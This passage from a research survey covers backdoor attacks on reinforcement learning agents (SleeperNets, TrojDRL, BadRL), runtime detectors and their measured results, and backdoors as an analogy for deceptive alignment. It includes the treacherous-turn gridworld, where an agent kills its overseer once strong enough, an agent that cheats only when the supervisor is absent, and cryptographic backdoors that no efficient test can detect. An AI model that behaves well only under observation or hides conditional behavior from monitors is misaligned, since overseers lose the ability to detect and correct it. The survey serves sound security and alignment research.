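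SleeperNets avoids the first problem by making the poisoned reward depend on what happens next. The attacker waits until the episode ends, estimates from the record how much reward followed the poisoned step, and subtracts that amount from the poisoned reward. In the example, the reward for the other action becomes −1 − 9 = −10, so its total is −10 + 9 = −1. The target action still totals 1 and is now the better choice. The attacker also adjusts the reward for the preceding step so that the poisoning doesn't change the value of ordinary play.

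Rathbun and colleagues prove two guarantees for an exact form of this correction. A policy is optimal in triggered states only if it always takes the target action there, and optimal in clean states only if it would also be optimal in the original task. The guarantees assume that the learning algorithm finds an optimal policy, that the trigger never occurs naturally, that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy. In practice, the attacker can only estimate these values. Even when the assumptions hold, the corrected rewards can be arbitrarily large, and a user who checks for outliers might notice them.

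The first counterexample also suggests a weakness in BadRL. With rewards of +1 and −1, the attacker gives the target action a lead of 2 over any other action. That is enough in the first Breakout state above, where the target action lowers the return by 0.1, but not in the second, where it lowers the return by 5. BadRL picks the steps with the highest attack values, where a constant reward is least likely to be enough. Results from Rathbun and colleagues fit this explanation. On Breakout, their BadRL variant succeeded 40.8% of the time with a constant of 1 and 99.3% with a constant of 5. Their TrojDRL variant, which doesn't select steps this way, reached 98.5% with a constant of 1.

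### Conflicting results

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks in six environments. The table gives the maximum poisoning rate in each environment and the attack success rates. The TrojDRL variant could not change the agent's actions, and the BadRL variant used a handmade trigger instead of a tuned one.

| Environment | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL variant | BadRL variant |
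|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Qbert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

On Breakout, TrojDRL succeeded 26.78% of the time in one paper and 99.8% in the other. Most of this gap probably comes from the poisoning rate, which was up to ten times higher in the second. Rathbun and colleagues also trained their agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization) and used a 6×6 checkerboard trigger, while the original TrojDRL experiments used an older actor-critic method and a patch with a quarter of the area.

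The BadRL variant was at a disadvantage in two ways. First, it lacked the tuned trigger, which Cui and colleagues consider important at low poisoning rates. Rathbun and colleagues left out the tuning because an attacker could add it to any of the three methods, and they wanted to compare only the rewards. Second, they measured success by adding the trigger to every state of a clean episode, whereas Cui and colleagues counted only the states their attacker had chosen. An agent that learned its backdoor from a few states where a wrong action does the most damage may well ignore the trigger in other states. The 0.2% on Highway Merge is therefore a result for only part of BadRL, on a test it was not designed for.

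SleeperNets reached nearly 100% success in Highway Merge even when the researchers turned off the subtraction of later rewards and used a constant reward half as large as TrojDRL's. Highway Merge looks like an environment where a constant reward should fail. The agent has to move left to make room for a vehicle entering the highway, but the target action is to merge right, which can cause a crash and make the agent lose all its later reward. Something other than the subtraction must therefore account for much of SleeperNets' lead, perhaps that its attacker edits complete episodes. The subtraction did matter in Car Racing, where success was about 23% without it and at least 97% with it.

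These results also vary widely between runs. Each is an average over three training runs, and the standard deviation is 29 percentage points for TrojDRL on Highway Merge and 47 for both older attacks in Car Racing.

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished agent by editing its weights, without access to its training or any data. They also list Breakout success rates of 26.90% for TrojDRL and 89.92% for BadRL. The TrojDRL figure is probably not independent support for Cui and colleagues, because the two papers' tables probably share a source. TrojDRL's clean performance is identical in both, to two decimal places, in all four games they have in common. For three of those games, the figures for the damage done by the trigger differ only in the tens digit (on Breakout, 3.13% and 53.13%), so one of the tables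 may contain misprints.

All the backdoored agents described so far existed only in simulation, but in January 2026 researchers tested a backdoor on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

### Detecting a backdoor while the agent runs

Supervising an agent's training cannot rule out a backdoor if an attacker can edit the weights afterward. Runtime detection checks, while the agent is running, whether the current input has activated a backdoor. Three defenses published in 2026 do this by watching for unusual action probabilities, unfamiliar behavior, or moves known to cause harm.

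BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, monitors the probability that a policy gives to each action. The defender first records the mean and standard deviation of each action's probability in clean runs. At each later step, the detector measures how many standard deviations each probability is from its mean, squares these distances, and takes half their sum as the drift score. For example, if an action's probability averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.45 is four standard deviations and adds 8 to the score. The detector combines the average score with the share of steps that have rare scores, and flags a run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

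Yu and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.90 on each of four Atari games. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not show the false alarm rate at any particular one.

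BehaviorGuard can also replace the agent's actions. After five high-drift steps in a row, it does so half the time, using the action that was most common at the same time step in clean runs, regardless of what is on the screen. In Breakout, this raised the triggered agent's average score from 33.1 to 517.8, compared with 445.3 for the undefended agent without the trigger. The result is surprising because the right move in Breakout depends on the ball. Calibration and 1,000 test episodes took 35 minutes in total, while SHINE, a 2024 defense that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, took almost seven hours.

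The method's main requirement is a reliable clean baseline. Yu and colleagues argue that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present. Detecting that drift requires a clean agent for comparison, which someone who has downloaded a single policy may not have. The baseline may also need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimize drift to future work.

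Yu and colleagues' comparison with older defenses also conflicts with other results. In their Breakout test, the agent with the projection defense scored 220.7 points with the trigger and 212.2 without it, less than half its normal score. Chen, Chin and colleagues had found that projection restored most of the lost performance. Since Yu and colleagues' agent scored poorly even without a trigger, their projection was probably removing information that the agent needed. They also report that SHINE achieved full recovery on Breakout, but Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results on Atari, even with its official code and help from its first author.

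*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) requires only that the defender can observe states and actions and has a clean environment for testing, so it does not need action probabilities. Guo and Huang collect 20,000 episodes in that environment and train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to predict an episode's final reward. The uncertainty is low for behavior close to what the model has seen and high for unfamiliar behavior, so a triggered action should stand out.

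The model takes whole episodes as input, but a defender must act before the episode ends to stop an action. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps observed so far to the endings of many recorded episodes, calculates the uncertainty of the current step in each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. In tests on seven games, its mean AUROC was 0.856 for observation triggers and 0.859 for opponent-action triggers. STRIP, a defense designed for image classifiers, scored higher on observation triggers (0.900) but requires action probabilities.

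Guo and Huang also tested a backdoor written as an "if" statement that switches to a second policy. Wang and colleagues had avoided this design in BackdooRL because a user could find it in the code, but a user who can only query the agent can't see the code. STRIP and PolicyCleanse fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, perhaps because the written code responds only to the exact trigger, while a trained network often responds to similar inputs too. PolicyGuard averaged 0.868 and 0.878 because it examines the agent's behavior rather than the backdoor's mechanism.

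With these scores, PolicyGuard would still raise many false alarms. Against a newer attack on Breakout, it had an AUROC of 0.864, caught 79.6% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 9.7% of normal ones. If 10 of every 1,000 steps were triggered, it would catch about 8 of them and raise about 96 false alarms. The tests used equal numbers of steps from normal and backdoored policies, which obscures this problem.

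Guo and Huang tested attackers who know about the detector in two of the contests from BackdooRL. These attackers chose harmful actions close to the victim's normal ones to keep the uncertainty low. The agent did not learn the backdoor at poisoning rates up to 40%. Above 40%, the backdoor worked, but the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above normal.

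Plan2Cleanse, by Chen, Chin and colleagues, uses tree search before deployment to find opponent moves that sharply reduce the agent's reward. At runtime, the defender checks whether the opponent's current move is close to one of these. If it is, the planner simulates several hundred short continuations and replaces the agent's action with the one that leads to the highest reward. Otherwise, the agent acts as usual, so its clean performance does not change. The method needs a simulator that can run the agent from its current state, but no clean data or access to the network's parameters.

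In a simulated mobile network, Plan2Cleanse's search found a trigger on 73.5% of random seeds even for backdoors that rarely responded to their triggers, compared with 12.1% for PolicyCleanse. In the humanoid race, its repair raised the triggered agent's win rate to 53.3%, above the normal agent's 47.0%, so some of the gain must come from planning ahead, which would help any agent, rather than from removing the backdoor. In the ant race, the repaired agent's win rate was 31.3%, below the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining.

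Computing each replacement action in these races takes about 2,000 simulated steps. In the mobile network, where the planner looks only one step ahead, it takes about 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that system. The search can miss rare triggers, and by default it measures harm only as lost reward. A defender can use another measure, such as falls or dropped connections, but must decide in advance which kinds of harm to look for.

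## Why alignment researchers compare backdoors with AI that behaves well only in training

TrojDRL, by Kiourti and colleagues, and BackdooRL, by Wang and colleagues, study the security of agents that users get from someone else. Other researchers connected these attacks with AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. One worry in that field is that an AI could behave well during testing and badly later, even if nobody attacked it.

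### The treacherous turn in a toy world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this scenario the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI has goals its developers would reject, but it cooperates while it is weak because they could still shut it down. Once they can no longer stop it, it pursues its own goals. A weak AI has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so its good behavior is poor evidence of what it will do later.

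In 2016 Stuart Armstrong turned the idea into a toy model with characters from a Legend of Zelda video game. The agent, Link, wants hearts. A shopkeeper wants crystals dropped into a hole and gives Link hearts from a machine in return. Link could get more hearts by operating the machine himself, so the shopkeeper surrounds himself and the machine with ice and keeps a kill switch. But a bow somewhere on the map can break the ice and also kill the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper can't forbid Link to pick it up, because Link needs it to reach some of the crystals, which are also behind ice. Link delivers crystals until he is able to kill the shopkeeper, and then takes over the machine.

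In *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*, Trazzi (2018) wrote a playable version and trained an agent in it. Each game lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, Link has a weak bow that kills the shopkeeper half the time, then a "bow of light" that never fails. Link gains 1 point for a heart and loses 10 for a shot the shopkeeper survives, 100 for trying the machine while the shopkeeper is alive, and 0.1 for most other actions.

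With these rewards, killing the shopkeeper is worthwhile only in the second half. With the weak bow, Link misses once on average for every kill, and each miss loses 10 points. After a kill, the machine gives Link a heart worth 1 point, and the map resets. With the bow of light, Link loses almost no points per kill. After 2,000 games, Link delivered crystals in the first half of each game and killed the shopkeeper in the second.

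This agent had learned two behaviors and switched between them according to something it could see, much as a backdoored agent does. Trazzi pointed out that it had not modeled its supervisor or hidden any intentions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in the comments. The agent had needed many games of trial and error to learn that killing the shopkeeper brought reward, and Shah thought the demonstration would be much more convincing if the agent turned on the shopkeeper at its first opportunity. Trazzi agreed that the agent had made many treacherous turns during training, the first of which a real shopkeeper would have noticed.

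Another commenter suggested treating the first 1,999 games as planning in Link's mind and only the last as real. That would answer Shah's objection for an AI that could predict its supervisor's reactions without testing them, but Link could not. Shah accepted that an agent given an accurate model of its world could plan a treacherous turn on the first try, but was more interested in an agent that had to learn how its world behaves.

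### Implanting a turn

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued that backdoors, which they call Trojans, are a "microcosm for studying treacherous turns." Backdoor research had shown that a model can contain a dangerous mode of behavior that its users don't see. A future AI that plans ahead might likewise have a plan that its designers don't know about. Tools that find a backdoor, or reconstruct the conditions that activate it, might therefore help uncover such plans.

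This argument concerns what a network can contain and doesn't explain how the behavior gets there. The example of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring, has the same limit. People put that behavior in deliberately, so the case is closer to a backdoor than to a treacherous turn.

In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tried to produce a treacherous turn without planting one. They began with Trazzi's game. Trazzi's agent had used a lookup table instead of a neural network and had memorized one sequence of moves, so it failed completely if Link started in a different place. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore randomized the positions of Link and most of the objects. They also changed the rewards so that, once Link had the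 bow of light, taking over the machine would always earn more reward than delivering crystals. They then trained neural networks with PPO.

The agents never made a treacherous turn. Once an agent had learned to deliver crystals, it stopped exploring and never discovered the more profitable alternative. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the penalty at every step and the rarity of the important events. The result shows that PPO explored this game poorly, but it is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would make a treacherous turn, because that system might not need to find the alternative by chance.

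They then planted the behavior, using the bow of light as a trigger. Each agent trained in four clean and four poisoned copies of the game at once. The clean copies never included the bow and rewarded only delivering crystals. The poisoned copies gave the agent the bow from the start and rewarded only killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. A second version used only starting positions from which using the machine earned more reward. A third agent learned by imitating a scripted player, much as BackdooRL's victim had learned from recorded games.

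The table gives success rates over 100 games in each setting. A game counted as a success if Link never shot at the shopkeeper without the bow of light and did shoot at him with it.

| Agent | No bow of light | Bow from the start | Bow partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Planted backdoor, restricted starts | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| Imitation | 100% | 98% | 89% |
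| Scripted player | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the closest to a treacherous turn, because Link has to change sides during a game. The agents with planted backdoors had trained only in games where the bow was present throughout or absent throughout, so their scores of 88% and 75% show that the switch carried over to a situation they had not practiced. The measure is generous, however, because it counts shots and not what Link gained from them. With the bow from the start, the first agent took about eight steps per heart, while the scripted player took fewer than five.

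Ashcraft and colleagues also used Absent Supervisor, a small game from DeepMind in which the agent can take a shortcut to its goal. A supervisor, when present, punishes the agent for taking it. They included the supervisor in half the games, and the trained agents always took the long way when it was present and the shortcut when it was absent. They describe this as a planted backdoor, not a true treacherous turn. The distinction is hard to draw here because the game itself makes the shortcut the best route whenever the supervisor is absent. An agent could learn the same behavior from ordinary training if supervision was sometimes absent and the agent could detect this.

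Ashcraft and colleagues say that a planted turn is indistinguishable from a real one. This is plausible for outward behavior in a small game, but the two may still differ inside the network, and many backdoor detectors work by examining the network's internals.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

The most precise version of the comparison is in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. In deceptive alignment, a possibility related to the treacherous turn, a model reasons about the objective it is being trained on and decides to perform well unless it finds clues that it is no longer in training. The deceptive model corresponds to a backdoored model, and the clues correspond to the trigger. A model that behaves well both in and out of training corresponds to the unmodified model.

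The main difference is that ordinary training produces the deceptive model, with no attacker involved. ARC handles this by treating the training process as the attacker. This assumption is pessimistic, and it is hard to decide how to restrict the attacker, because an unrestricted attacker always wins but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

Inspecting a model in advance looks unpromising in the worst case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown in 2022 that an attacker can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the model. ARC's researchers therefore studied runtime detection. In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the problem becomes a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

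1. The attacker chooses an original function and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

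The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely could take any two functions that almost always agree and pick an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original and which was the backdoored copy.

How well the defender can do depends on the complexity of the class of functions available to the attacker. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *d*, measures this complexity as the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 above some cutoff on a number line and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but no cutoff labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. For neural networks, *d* is roughly comparable to the number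 of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

and no better. The ½ comes from guessing, and Θ(*d*ε) means proportional to *d*ε, up to constant factors. The defender therefore wins almost always if the two functions disagree much less often than once in *d* inputs.

The defender wins by training new models on the suspect function's answers. Suppose that *d* is 1,000 and the backdoored function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on 100,000 random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the input in question. If the sample contains no inputs on which the two functions differ, a good enough learning method makes a wrong prediction at most 1% of the time. There is about a 10% chance that the sample does contain such an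 input, but the defender can make this risk very small by repeating the process with new samples and taking a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger. If the functions differed on one input in a thousand, each sample would contain about 100 such inputs, and the new models could learn the backdoor too.

ARC sees some hope in this result but doubts that the method would work in practice. If a deceptive model often behaved differently from a well-behaved one on training inputs, ordinary training would remove the deception. Any deception that survives should therefore change the model's behavior on those inputs only rarely, which is the case the defender can win. But the method depends on random samples missing a randomly chosen trigger, and a deceptive model would decide when to defect by reasoning about its situation.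 Training a replacement from scratch might also produce another deceptive model for the same reasons.

Defense is harder when the defender's computing time is limited. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues proved that an attacker can change a program's answer on a single input so that no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. In their construction, the attacker changes one output of a function whose outputs look random, then scrambles the program so that nobody can efficiently tell whether it contains the change. This is a worst case, and efficient defense is possible for some simpler classes of functions. For decision trees of moderate size with evenly distributed inputs, a defender needs only about as much time as it takes to run the tree once.

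ARC considers it unlikely that training would produce anything as exact as this cryptographic construction, but trained networks are already hard to understand, which may be enough to hide a change. ARC's main reason for hope is that developers can observe the whole training process. A defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily find the cryptographic backdoor, and records of training might similarly help detect a deceptive model.

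### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The strongest similarity is that normal tests would not expose either a backdoored agent or a model that behaves well only in training. Every agent that Ashcraft and colleagues trained behaved perfectly without the bow of light, so a tester who never supplied the bow would have found nothing wrong. More training under normal conditions may not fix either problem, since it left BackdooRL's backdoors largely in place.

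The comparison is less exact for the rarity of the trigger. A trigger may be rare after deployment, but the attacker makes sure it occurs during training and rewards the agent for responding. Even at TrojDRL's low poisoning rate, the agent had 20,000 steps of practice. A deceptive model might have none, so it would have to infer from its surroundings that training was over and act correctly on that conclusion the first time, an ability that Shah found missing from Trazzi's agent. Backdoor experiments therefore can't show how likely this ability is to develop.

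The difference also affects defenses. An attacker's trigger is usually one pattern or event, so a defender can search for it. An AI that behaves well only in training could respond to many kinds of evidence that training has ended, so there may be no single patch or sequence of moves to find. Runtime defenses that look for unfamiliar behavior, such as PolicyGuard, depend less on a simple trigger, but they still need examples of normal behavior for comparison.

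The US government's TrojAI program provides the largest set of detection results for reinforcement learning agents. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes three rounds in which competing teams had to separate backdoored agents from clean ones. In one round, the trigger was a cross of lava squares on a grid. In another, it was a pattern of colors on the walls, which the agent had to remember after losing sight of it. The third used a simulated wheeled robot, and the trigger was bystanders moving in formation around it. Detectors that passed a minimum standard had average AUROCs of 0.989, 0.947 and 0.950, respectively.

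These scores are high, but the organizers gave the teams sample models to develop their detectors on, and nobody has a comparable collection of deceptively aligned models. There is also some evidence that more capable agents are harder to classify. In the round with colored walls, detectors correctly classified about 95% of models with lower clean rewards and 85% of those with higher ones, though this round had only 48 models. The robot round showed a similar pattern.

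The program also looked for conditional failures that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" Trojans. For example, an image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass and then fail to recognize a cow elsewhere. Such failures weaken one objection to the comparison because they show that ordinary training can create something like a trigger without an attacker.

The natural Trojans were weaker than planted backdoors. In one test, the evaluation team searched for small patches that would make traffic sign classifiers consistently misread a sign. Excluding patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. These tests used image classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents. Natural Trojans are also evidence that triggers can arise by accident, not evidence of deception, because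 a classifier that relies on grass is making a mistake.

Reese and colleagues also helped evaluate language models, which can carry conditional behavior too. Detection was much less successful with these models than with the small game-playing agents. In an October 2024 round, the submitted detectors had AUROCs below 0.6, not much better than guessing. The program's teams could reduce the effect of a backdoor they had found, but they couldn't be certain they had removed it completely. With a deceptive model, a defender might not even know which conditions to recreate to test a repair.
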